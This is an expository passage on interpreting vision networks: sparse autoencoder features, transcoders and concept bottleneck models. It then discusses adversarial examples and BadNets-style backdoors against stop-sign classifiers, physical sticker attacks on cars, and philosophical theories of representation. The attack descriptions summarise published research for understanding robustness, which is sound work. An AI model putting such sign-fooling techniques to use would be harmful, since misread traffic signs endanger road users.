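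A feature for written words would help test whether a stop sign classifier uses the lettering. If switching the feature off lowered the "stop sign" score for ordinary stop signs, the lettering must have been contributing. The set of 495 features is imprecise for this test because the researchers chose it by comparing pictures with and without added text, so some of the features may respond to the text's background or position.

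### Explanations from a blank picture

People can't look through the pictures for each of thousands of features, so researchers have begun to use language models to describe the features. They usually give the model the pictures that activate a feature most, but the description may name the wrong object, as with the dog and the tennis ball.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, interpreted features without using example pictures. They used models that combine a picture-processing network with a language model, including Google's Gemma 3. They gave each model a plain white image, added one feature's direction to the activations at every position, and asked the model to describe the image. Since the image is blank, anything specific in the description should come from the added feature.

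To check a description, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures from it and measured whether these activated the feature more than randomly chosen pictures did. The table shows the probability that a generated picture activated the feature more than a random one, where 0.5 is chance. For the methods that use pictures, the researchers highlighted the active regions with a heatmap.

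| Source of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature added | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five most activating pictures | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both combined | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The blank image alone gives worse descriptions than the pictures do, but it can add information they miss. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the blank image most outperformed the pictures on another measure, the overlap between the described object and the region where the feature was active. The blank image often led to a description of a background, such as branches. For 125 of the 300 features in each model, the method using pictures named an animal instead, probably because an animal was sitting in front of the branches. When the researchers covered the inactive parts of the pictures instead of adding heatmaps, the number fell to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for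 InternVL3-14B. These counts don't show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers selected the features for the size of the disagreement.

### Local and global features

Features also differ in how much of the picture they depend on. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, cropped each picture twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch. The two crops overlap almost entirely, but each shared patch has a different position and slightly different surroundings. A feature that responds to a local detail, such as fur, should stay active on that detail. Other features became active in quite different places in the second crop, which suggests that they depend on the picture as a whole.

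Ro and colleagues used this difference to divide the features of three CLIP networks into local and global ones. They subtracted one group at a time from the activations and trained new linear probes on what remained. The table shows the results for two of the networks. The segmentation score is the intersection over union, as in Network Dissection, averaged over classes and multiplied by 100.

| Network | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
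|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 74.8% | 25.9 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Global | 75.5% | 26.0 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Local | 64.9% | 11.7 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | None | 80.7% | 24.9 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Global | 82.1% | 24.0 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Local | 82.9% | 15.5 |

Removing the local features made segmentation much worse in both networks, as expected if marking pixels requires local detail. It would presumably also harm the performance of a network that has to find the edge of a crosswalk.

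Part of the damage may reflect how much Ro and colleagues removed. In CLIP-B/16, 17,329 features are local and 7,247 are global, and in ordinary patches the local ones are about nineteen times as active in total. Removing them therefore removes most of the autoencoder's feature activity in those patches. Removing equally active sets of local and global features would be a fairer comparison.

In the larger network, probe accuracy on ImageNet rose when the researchers removed either group of features. Removing features can't add information about the picture, so it must have made the remaining information easier for a probe to use. CLIP itself may still depend on the removed features, so good probe results don't establish which features a network uses.

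### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network but not how the network produced it. A *transcoder* approximates one step of the computation. It takes the input of an MLP block, computes a sparse list of features, and uses them to predict the block's output. If the prediction is accurate enough, researchers can replace the block with the transcoder and see which features it uses.

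In a *cross-layer transcoder*, features from earlier layers also contribute directly. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such transcoders on two versions of CLIP. With xᵢ for the input of the MLP block in layer i, the equations are

zᵢ = φ(xᵢEᵢ)

ŷⱼ = z₁W₁ⱼ + z₂W₂ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼⱼ

where zᵢ contains the features of layer i, φ makes them sparse, and each table of weights Wᵢⱼ carries features from layer i to the predicted output ŷⱼ of layer j. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual outputs, added up over all layers. Some versions add a sparsity penalty, while the version below keeps the 128 largest positive features.

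The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, after transcoders replaced all twelve MLP blocks of CLIP ViT-B/32. The original network scores 61.65%.

| Type of transcoder | Replaced for the CLS token only | Replaced for the CLS token and all patches |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each layer | 61.40% | 53.89% |
| Cross-layer | 61.74% | 51.12% |

Replacing the blocks with transcoders for the CLS token alone does not reduce accuracy, but this is the easier test because the original blocks still process every patch, and the CLS token gets its information about the picture from the patches through the attention heads. When transcoders process the patches too, small errors accumulate from layer to layer, and accuracy falls by about ten points.

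Cross-layer transcoders are more complicated than separate ones and about as accurate. Their advantage is that they express each predicted output as a sum of contributions from identified layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues ranked these contributions for the final layer on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 80.54% with all twelve contributions, 74.94% without the top-ranked one, and 80.56% with only the top four.

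A transcoder could in principle show whether a late feature for a whole stop sign depends on early features for red paint or for edges. But it would leave out an essential part of the computation, because transcoders replace only the MLP blocks, and the attention heads combine information from different parts of the sign.

### Are the features real?

Shi and colleagues name the same problems that made Järve and colleagues cautious: features can split, blend or change from one training run to the next. For example, a longer list of features may replace "octagonal" with separate features for near and distant octagons. The combined "red octagon" feature shows that blending can even give the lowest training loss.

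A list of features may be useful even if it isn't unique. "Near octagon" and "distant octagon" may describe the activity as accurately as "octagonal" does, only in more detail. If engineers want to reduce the influence of written words, it may not matter whether they switch off one broad feature or ten narrow ones. But a useful list may not show whether the network stores red and octagonal separately. A feature that combines the two can't settle that, and neither can more pictures of ordinary stop signs, which are both red and octagonal. Pictures of no-entry signs and blue octagons would help, because each has only one of these properties and the combined feature would explain them poorly.

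When many features are tested, some will also pass by chance. If none of an autoencoder's 49,152 features is meaningful but each has a 1% chance of passing a test, about 490 will still pass. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, corrected for this in a small language model by comparing each feature with an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection to the label. Of 512 highly active features, the method identified 129 as carrying information about whether a film review was positive, with at most 10% of those expected to be false discoveries.

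Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a feature that responds to actors' names may be real but unrelated to whether the review is positive. The correction also tests only whether a feature is associated with the label, not whether the network uses it.

Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values, and that these scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations. High scores on those evaluations are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

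Tests that interfere with the network partly answer this question. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their blank-image experiment with random vectors of the same length, and with the directions of other, randomly chosen features. The descriptions were substantially worse on every measure, so the original descriptions depended on the particular direction added. But a list of nearly random directions, each with its own descriptions, might also do well. Testing this would require repeating the whole experiment with such a list.

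If researchers can name a concept and label examples of it in advance, they often don't need an autoencoder to find its direction. For "octagonal", they can train a probe, or subtract the average activations for images without octagons from the average for images with them. Autoencoders are more useful for finding features that nobody thought to look for.

### Networks with named attributes

A *concept bottleneck model* is built to classify pictures using a list of named concepts, such as "red" or "round", as an alternative to searching for concepts in a trained network. One part of the model estimates how likely it is that each concept applies to the picture. The other part predicts the class using only these estimates.

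Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, developed a version of this design that groups the concepts into attributes, such as colour, shape and symbol. An ordinary neural network gives each attribute a set of probabilities that add up to one, and the second part combines them:

P(class | picture) = Σ P(class | attributes) × P(colour | picture) × P(shape | picture) × P(symbol | picture)

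The sum runs over every combination of attribute values. Suppose that for one picture the first part gives "red" a probability of 0.8, "octagon" 0.9 and "STOP" 0.95, and that only a red octagon marked STOP counts as a stop sign. The probability of a stop sign is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.68. If the answer is wrong, one can see which attribute was to blame, and calculate how the answer would change if "red" had a probability of 1. (It would be 0.86.)

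The second part can learn the connection between attributes and classes from data, or people can write it as rules. Training data from German signs would contain no red octagon without the word STOP, so the data couldn't determine how to classify one. With rules, people can decide that case in advance and add Japan's red triangular stop sign.

The formula relies on two assumptions, which Chen and colleagues consider mild. The first is that the attributes contain everything in the picture that matters for the class, so a cue missing from the list, such as a plate exempting right turns, can't affect the answer. The second is that the attributes are independent of one another given the picture. This can fail when the picture is unclear. Suppose a blurred sign is equally likely to be a red octagon or a blue square. Red and octagon each have a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives a red octagon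 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.5. It also gives a total of 0.5 to red squares and blue octagons, which should have a probability of zero.

Chen and colleagues report that their design beat three other concept-based models on four image datasets and was competitive with an ordinary network. They also proved that its total error can't exceed a weighted sum of the errors of its parts. But the design requires every training image, or at least every class, to be labelled with its colour, shape and symbol.

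The attribute names can also be misleading. The part of the model that recognises attributes is an ordinary neural network, so its "octagon" output may respond to a stop sign's lettering, as a probe for "octagonal" may.

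## Adversarial examples: what misread signs show

A network may label a stop sign as a speed limit sign because someone has altered it in a way that drivers would ignore, even though the sign is still red and eight-sided and still reads STOP. Unlike the failures in the earlier experiments with incomplete signs, these don't depend on a missing cue. They raise the question of whether the network has learned the category "stop sign" or a different category that usually gives the same answers.

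### Ordinary errors, shortcuts and attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a network misreads it while people don't. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a formal definition. If f(x) is the class that a network assigns to picture x, then x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if

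f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. In a *targeted* attack, the network must also give one particular wrong answer. The true class has to stay the same. Repainting a stop sign as a yield sign would change the network's answer too, but the new answer would be right.

The overexposed priority sign in the German contest caused ordinary errors, because the bad lighting was an accident. An adversarial example is a picture made by deliberately searching for a change that makes the network fail, so it can exist even where ordinary errors are extremely rare. A shortcut is a cue that a network relies on. Attackers can exploit a shortcut they know of, but a network may have adversarial examples without relying on any shortcut that people could name. Attackers can also create a shortcut. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg altered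 a network's training data so that the network classified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit sign.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a single unit computes the "stop sign" score directly from a picture's n inputs, with weights w₁ to wₙ. To lower the score as far as possible without changing any input by more than ε, we lower every input that has a positive weight by ε and raise every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change takes ε times the absolute value of the weight off the score, so the total change is

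Δs = −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour picture of 48 × 48 pixels has 6,912 inputs. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, so the absolute weights add up to 345.6. Changing every input by ε = 0.0078, in whichever direction lowers the score, reduces the score by 0.0078 × 345.6, or about 2.7. Each change is two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, too small for anyone to notice, but together they lower a stop sign's score from 2 to −0.7 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.33.

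Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect, because most of them would cancel out. Their typical effect is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.03 here. This is why a network can cope with camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the direction of every change.

For small changes to an image, a deep network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient of the score in place of the weights. Stevinson and colleagues credit Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) with the idea that this near-linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable. The calculation explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces networks that respond to patterns people can't see.

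### The stop sign with stickers

A camera on the street wouldn't reliably record a change of two brightness steps. But in the example above, changing 5% of the inputs by 0.16 each would lower the score as much as changing all of them by 0.0078. Visible changes to a small area can therefore replace an invisible change to the whole picture.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real American stop sign. They computed the sticker pattern using the parameters of the network they wanted to fool, and made it look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. They tested two classifiers, one that distinguished 17 types of American sign and one trained on the German benchmark with American stop signs in place of the German ones.

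| Training signs | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Stickers succeed, fixed camera | Stickers succeed, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 91% | 100% | 84.8% |
| German, with American stop signs | 95.7% | 80% | 87.5% |

The fixed camera took pictures from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. The first network classified the sign with stickers as "speed limit 45" in all 15 pictures, but classified the same sign correctly without them. A different design, which imitated graffiti lettering, succeeded in 10 of the 15.

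The first network gave "speed limit 45" an average probability of only 0.62. "Stop" ranked second in 13 of the 15 pictures, with a probability as high as 0.31 in one of them. So the stickers didn't always remove the evidence for a stop sign, and in some pictures they seem to have added slightly stronger evidence for something else.

### From a cropped picture to a car

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture around the sign by hand. Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that a car has to find the sign first. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the altered signs, and both found these signs about as well as unaltered ones.

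Lu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, but a detector places its boxes less exactly, so the sticker pattern keeps shifting within the box. The detectors also received more pixels and more of the surroundings than the classifiers, whose input images were only 32 × 32 pixels.

Imprecise boxes can't be the whole explanation. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures less carefully, the stickers still produced the intended wrong answer in 70% of cases for one network and 60% for the other. The stickers may also have failed on the detectors because the researchers had computed them for other networks. YOLO was trained on COCO, which has no class for speed limit signs, so it couldn't have mistaken a stop sign for one. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with such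 a sign, and Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their method later fooled YOLO.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed limit signs. Later tests suggest that such successes are uncommon. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models, of which two could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs. They used three published methods for hiding a sign from a recognition system, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Because carmakers keep their networks secret, the researchers computed the patterns on two public networks, hoping the patterns would also work on the cars.

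This gave 30 combinations of method, public network, car and sign, and the researchers tried each three times. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, which both used stop signs and the same car, the attack succeeded all three times. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for networks other than the ones used to compute the patterns.

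Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work throughout the approach. If it works with a probability of 0.9 at each of ten independent moments, it works at all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But memory makes it easier to make a car report a sign that doesn't exist, because one false detection is enough.

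Memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks. The one car the researchers fooled has this memory, while the other car that reads stop signs lacks it and resisted every attack. The cars' networks may have differed too much from the public ones. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, so they don't cover ordinary driving. A car with this memory can also display the right sign even if its network misreads many individual pictures.

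### Real patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small changes to a picture can fool a network because they alter patterns that are really associated with a class. Let the label y of a picture x be 1 or −1, and let f be a feature whose value f(x) averages zero across pictures. The feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if this average stays positive even when every picture is given the allowed change that lowers y × f(x) the most. A *non-robust* feature is useful on unchanged pictures but fails this stricter test.

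Suppose that every stop sign picture contains a faint pattern that raises or lowers each of its 6,912 inputs by 0.005, and that pictures of other signs contain the reverse. Random variation of about 0.1 per input hides the pattern from people. But a feature that compares all the inputs with the pattern and averages the results reduces the variation to 0.1 / √6,912, or about 0.001, so it gives the right answer almost every time. If someone shifts each input by 0.0078 against the pattern, the average goes from 0.005 to about −0.003, and the feature indicates the wrong class.

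To test whether real pictures contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each of a set of CIFAR-10 pictures. They altered each picture slightly so that a trained network assigned it to the new class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all of these labels look wrong to a person: a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". The researchers then trained a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels, and it classified unaltered pictures well.

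The visible content of the training pictures had almost no connection with the labels, so the new network must have learned from the tiny changes. If the changes had exploited only accidental flaws in the first network, they couldn't have taught the new network to recognise real ships. The experiment is strong evidence that CIFAR-10 contains useful patterns that people don't notice. It doesn't prove that these patterns cause all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit such patterns.

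*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary features. If they are, a network should learn good general-purpose features from them alone, a stricter requirement than matching pictures with labels.

If road sign networks rely on such patterns, their category of stop signs differs somewhat from ours. A network would be sorting pictures partly by something that accompanies stop signs in its training data but has nothing to do with their colour, shape or lettering. Its answers would match ours on ordinary pictures but differ once someone altered the pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes, less drastically, that many non-robust features respond to small, recognisable parts of objects, such as a dog's nose. On a stop sign, this could be one corner of the white border. The network would then be relying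 too heavily on a real but easily disturbed detail of the sign.

### Features that interfere with each other

Small changes can also add up through interference between features whose directions overlap. Suppose that a hundred unrelated features each overlap with the "stop sign" direction by 0.1. In an ordinary picture, perhaps three of them are fully active, adding at most 0.3 to the readout. A bias of −0.3 removes this. An attacker who activates all hundred by only 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, so 0.2 remains after the bias.

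Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea in small artificial networks whose features they knew. They used the overlaps between features to calculate the most damaging change to an input, then compared it with the changes that a standard attack found. Their similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0. When a network had enough room to give each class its own perpendicular direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

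The results for real pictures are weaker. The researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced information about the ten classes through a narrow layer before the output. With two units in this layer, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes' scores with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The two-unit networks also classified poorly, with an accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

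Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their artificial networks, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability. *Adversarial training*, which adds altered pictures with correct labels to the training set, made these networks more resistant and reduced their superposition. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they had only indirect evidence. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of resistant networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. They couldn't change the superposition in these networks directly, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the networks more resistant.

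They also counted the autoencoder features active in the last group of layers. An attack made of many small steps raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if it worked by activating many interfering features. A simpler, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found results that point the other way. They measured the number of *effective features* in a layer as

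F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one of them has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, they count as only 1.2. If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this number. It lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes, but up to doubled it in tasks with two. Wider networks were also more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers ended up with as many as four times the original number.

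These findings may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis. Sorting pictures into 1,000 ImageNet classes is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet-18, and Bereska and colleagues found that hard tasks and limited room lead to fewer features. More features also don't necessarily cause more harmful interference, which depends on how the features' directions overlap. But the results show that less superposition doesn't always go with more resistance.

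If interference is the cause, a network may well have a feature that matches our category of stop signs. Its "stop sign" direction could follow stop signs accurately in ordinary pictures, and the error would come from slight activity in many unrelated features.

### A boundary in the wrong place

The *decision boundary* between two classes is the set of pictures for which the network scores both classes equally. Training moves the boundary to separate the labelled pictures, but its exact position between them depends partly on chance factors such as the starting weights.

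In the earlier calculation, the distance from the stop sign picture to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, or 2 / 4.16 = 0.48. Two pictures that differ by 0.3 at every input are about 25 apart. So the boundary can pass very close to a stop sign even when the nearest picture of another sign is far away.

Every adversarial example lies on the wrong side of some decision boundary, whatever its cause, so the boundary is a separate explanation only if its position is an accident of one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term *adversarial bugs* for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights, and distinguishes them from examples that use non-robust features.

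If adversarial examples are only bugs, a new network trained on them shouldn't learn anything about ordinary pictures. The network in the CIFAR-10 experiment did, so bugs can't be the complete explanation. Bugs also shouldn't fool networks with different weights. Two of the attacks by Wang and colleagues fooled a car whose network the researchers couldn't access, so those two probably exploited something that several networks share. The 28 failures fit bugs and interference equally well. In the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues, only 5% of attacks carried over to another network when training left the arrangement of features to chance, compared with 98% when the training data forced nearly the same arrangement on both.

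If a boundary is misplaced by accident, the network labels pictures like those it trained on as we would, but its answers to other pictures follow no consistent rule, so it hasn't learned a separate category of its own. A second network trained on the same signs would probably misread different altered pictures. More varied training pictures might then improve the boundary, but they wouldn't stop a network from using a pattern invisible to people if that pattern still correlated with the label.

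## Does an internal state represent a stop sign?

When a network labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit 45", the answer is wrong because the sign still means stop. It is less clear that anything inside the network was wrong, since the pixels and the weights determined every activation. An internal state can be wrong about a sign only if it stands for something. Here, to *represent* a thing is to stand for it in a way that allows for error. Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation, as Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Every network clearly has representations in that weaker sense.

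### An argument in four premises

Take a network with a direction in one of its last layers whose value is high for nearly every picture of a stop sign and low for nearly every other picture. Call this value S. One can argue as follows that S represents stop signs:

1. S varies with the presence of stop signs.
2. Later layers use S because it varies with stop signs.
3. Training kept S because it varies with stop signs.
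4. A state that meets these three conditions represents stop signs.

The first three premises describe the network, so experiments can at least partly test them. The fourth is a philosophical claim about what representing requires. It combines two kinds of theory about what a state represents, which philosophers call its *content*. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor based their theories on correlation and causation. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, in works published from 1984 onward, based theirs on biological function, an approach called *teleosemantics*. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* explains that all of them wanted to show how a purely physical system could represent the world as a matter of objective fact.

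That aim rules out meaning that people confer on things. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the stop sign as an example of this conferred, or *derived*, meaning. A red octagon means "stop" only because people have collectively arranged that it should. A driver's thought about the sign is supposed to have its content without any such arrangement. So part of the question about S is whether it has content in the way the thought does, or only because people assign it a meaning, as they do with the sign.

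### What S varies with

A tree's rings carry information about its age, whether or not anyone counts them. Dretske defined this relation strictly in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on his definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and the state makes it certain, given suitable background circumstances. By that standard, S doesn't indicate stop signs if a no-entry sign in fog ever raises S.

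A looser measure is mutual information:

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

Here H(Z) is our uncertainty about whether a picture shows a stop sign, and H(Z | S) is our uncertainty once we know S. If half the pictures show stop signs, H(Z) is 1 bit. If S is high for 95% of the pictures with stop signs and 5% of those without, H(Z | S) is 0.29 bits, so S carries 0.71 bits of information about stop signs. A reasonably accurate network will nearly always have some state that satisfies the first premise in this sense.

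However, S also varies with other things, which creates the *disjunction problem* that Fodor made famous in 1984. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain mental state, but a fox in bad light sometimes causes it too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox", and a person who takes the fox for a dog has made no mistake. By the same rule, if a no-entry sign in fog raises S, then S means "stop sign or no-entry sign in fog" and is correct in both cases.

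Even when the network makes no mistakes, contents other than "stop sign" fit S. "Red octagonal thing" fits equally well wherever stop signs are the only red octagons. A pattern of pixels fits better than either, because the network computes S from the pixels alone. A high S guarantees that the pixels form one of the patterns that raise S, but not that there is a sign on the road. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the same difficulty about what makes a state represent cats rather than "cat-shaped things".

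Philosophers have tried several ways to exclude the unwanted contents. Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only causes under normal conditions count. This would exclude the fog but not the pixels, which lie between the sign and S even in perfect light. It also allows S to mean "stop sign in good light", as Fodor objected.

In his 1981 book, Dretske held that a state's content is fixed by whatever the state varies with during a learning period, and that later exceptions are errors. This seems to suit neural networks, since their training usually stops at a definite point. But a foggy no-entry sign would also have raised S if one had appeared during learning, so it seems arbitrary to exclude it because none did. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also finds a difficulty at this step in Dretske's account. One could answer that the foggy sign would have been labelled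 "no entry", and that training would then have weakened the response. That is a good answer, but it makes the content depend on the labels, and so on the people who supplied them.

Fodor's own proposal, first published in 1987, is to compare how the causes of S depend on one another. A foggy no-entry sign raises S only because stop signs do. Training could remove the response to foggy no-entry signs and keep the response to stop signs, but not the reverse. S therefore means "stop sign". However, the test seems to give the wrong result for pixel patterns, because stop signs raise S only through them. Fodor discussed this difficulty in 1990.

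In 1986 Dretske tried another way to exclude the intermediate steps. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, he argued, there is no fixed list of stimuli that its state could represent instead. A classifier with frozen weights has such a list, though a very long one. Tesla's system, which engineers retrained to find stop signs behind leaves, is closer to the creature Dretske described. Philosophers still dispute whether the ability to learn new ways of detecting something solves the problem.

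The first premise is therefore true of S, but so are the corresponding premises about red octagons and pixel patterns. If S represents stop signs in particular, it must be because of something other than correlation.

### What later layers do with S

A rock carries information about the temperature just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses this comparison to separate information from representation. Some states in a network also carry information without having the function of representing it. For example, we saw earlier that a probe can detect "red" in a layer even though the "stop sign" score doesn't depend on it.

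Even if switching off S changes the network's answers, the second premise also requires that later layers use S *because* it varies with stop signs. One objection is that these layers receive only a number and would treat it the same way if it varied with fire hydrants, so its connection with stop signs seems not to affect what they do.

However, a large weight on S explains only why the "stop sign" score goes up, and we need the correlation between S and stop signs to explain why it goes up for the right pictures. If we described only the weights and activations, the network's success on thousands of new pictures would look like a coincidence. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defends talk of representation in the brain on similar grounds, arguing that it connects internal processing with the features of the environment that an animal responds to and acts on. But the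 later layers have a large weight on S only because training put it there, so the "because" in the second premise depends on the third premise.

The way a system uses a state may also narrow down its content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts upstream theories, which base content on what causes a state, with downstream theories, which base it on the processing and behaviour the state drives. In a classifier, S drives only a class score, which fits "red octagon" as well as "stop sign". If a car brakes when S is high, "stop sign" fits better, because braking is useful at a stop sign but not at a red octagonal clock. On a downstream theory, the same direction could therefore have a more definite content in a car than in a benchmark test.

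### Whose purpose does S serve?

Teleosemantics relies on a notion of function from biology. The function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and natural selection kept hearts for that reason. Karen Neander gave a careful version of this definition in 1991. A part keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, so a damaged heart is still for pumping blood. An internal state can likewise be wrong. If S has the function of indicating stop signs, a high S is a mistake when the camera is facing a no-entry sign.

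Evolution works on populations of copies, whereas ordinary training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights. Most defenders of teleosemantics don't see this as an obstacle. Dretske allowed functions that arise through conditioning, and Papineau appealed to learning. Justin Garson proposed in 2011 that keeping some things and discarding others is enough for selection, even without copying. On any of these views, S can have a function if training strengthened the weights that produce S when S helped to lower the loss.

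Researchers can check this history much more easily for a network than for a frog. They can save copies of the network during training, or train another one without any stop signs and see whether a direction like S still appears. DINOv3 learned without labels, so if a probe found a direction for stop signs in it, training would have kept that direction for some other reason. The third premise would then be false, no matter how closely the direction followed stop signs.

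A more serious objection is that the purpose belongs to the people who labelled the pictures. A trackpad has the function of moving the cursor only because somebody designed it to do that. As an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories notes, a theory of where content first comes from can't use functions that depend on anyone's intentions, because intentions already have content. The people who labelled the pictures already knew what a stop sign was, and engineers chose to penalise the network for disagreeing with them. So S may have only a derived meaning, as the sign does.

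One reply is to compare the network with a sniffer dog. A trainer decides which smells earn a reward, but nobody concludes from this that the dog's response to explosives represents something only in the trainer's mind. Training a network depends on the trainer's intentions no more than training a dog does. The update rule uses only activations, errors and class numbers, and the same numbers would have produced the same weights even if they had been generated by accident.

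On this reply, the function of S depends on whether we take the labellers' intentions into account. S helped to lower the loss by matching their labels, including the mistaken ones. When a worker labelled a red octagonal toy as a stop sign, training rewarded a high S. If we ignore what the labellers meant, the function of S would be to indicate pictures that people label "stop sign". If we include their intentions, S can have the function of indicating real stop signs, but that function derives from those intentions. A system that learned from what happened after it stopped, or failed to stop, might avoid this choice, but an ordinary classifier can't.

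### Bacteria and frogs

Even without labellers, a history of selection can leave a function unclear. Dretske's example was an ocean bacterium containing tiny magnets. The magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which in its habitat is also downwards, into the low-oxygen water where it thrives. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacterium, it swims up and dies. This is a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen water. But if their function is to indicate magnetic north, they did so correctly, and the bacterium was just unlucky.

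Philosophers have the same argument about frogs, which shoot out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. Millikan distinguishes the *producer* of a signal, here the frog's visual system, from its *consumer*, the mechanism that moves the tongue. On her view, the signal means whatever has to be true for the consumer to succeed in the way that led selection to preserve it. The tongue mechanism succeeds when the frog gets food, so the signal means "frog food here". *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls, whose content depends on what the monkeys that hear them do. Neander emphasises the producer. She holds that the signal represents what the visual system responds to, which is small, dark, moving things, so a frog that swallows a pellet has represented it correctly.

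The layers that compute S from the pixels are its producer, and the later layers are its consumer. Under Neander's approach, S would represent a visible property such as "red octagonal thing". Under Millikan's, S would represent whatever has to be there for the later layers to do their job, which is a stop sign if that job is to find stop signs.

### Rival accounts of content

Philosophers disagree about what a frog's visual state represents when the frog detects a fly, so the fourth premise needs more support than the other three provide. The internal state S could satisfy those three and still represent red octagons rather than stop signs, or represent nothing.

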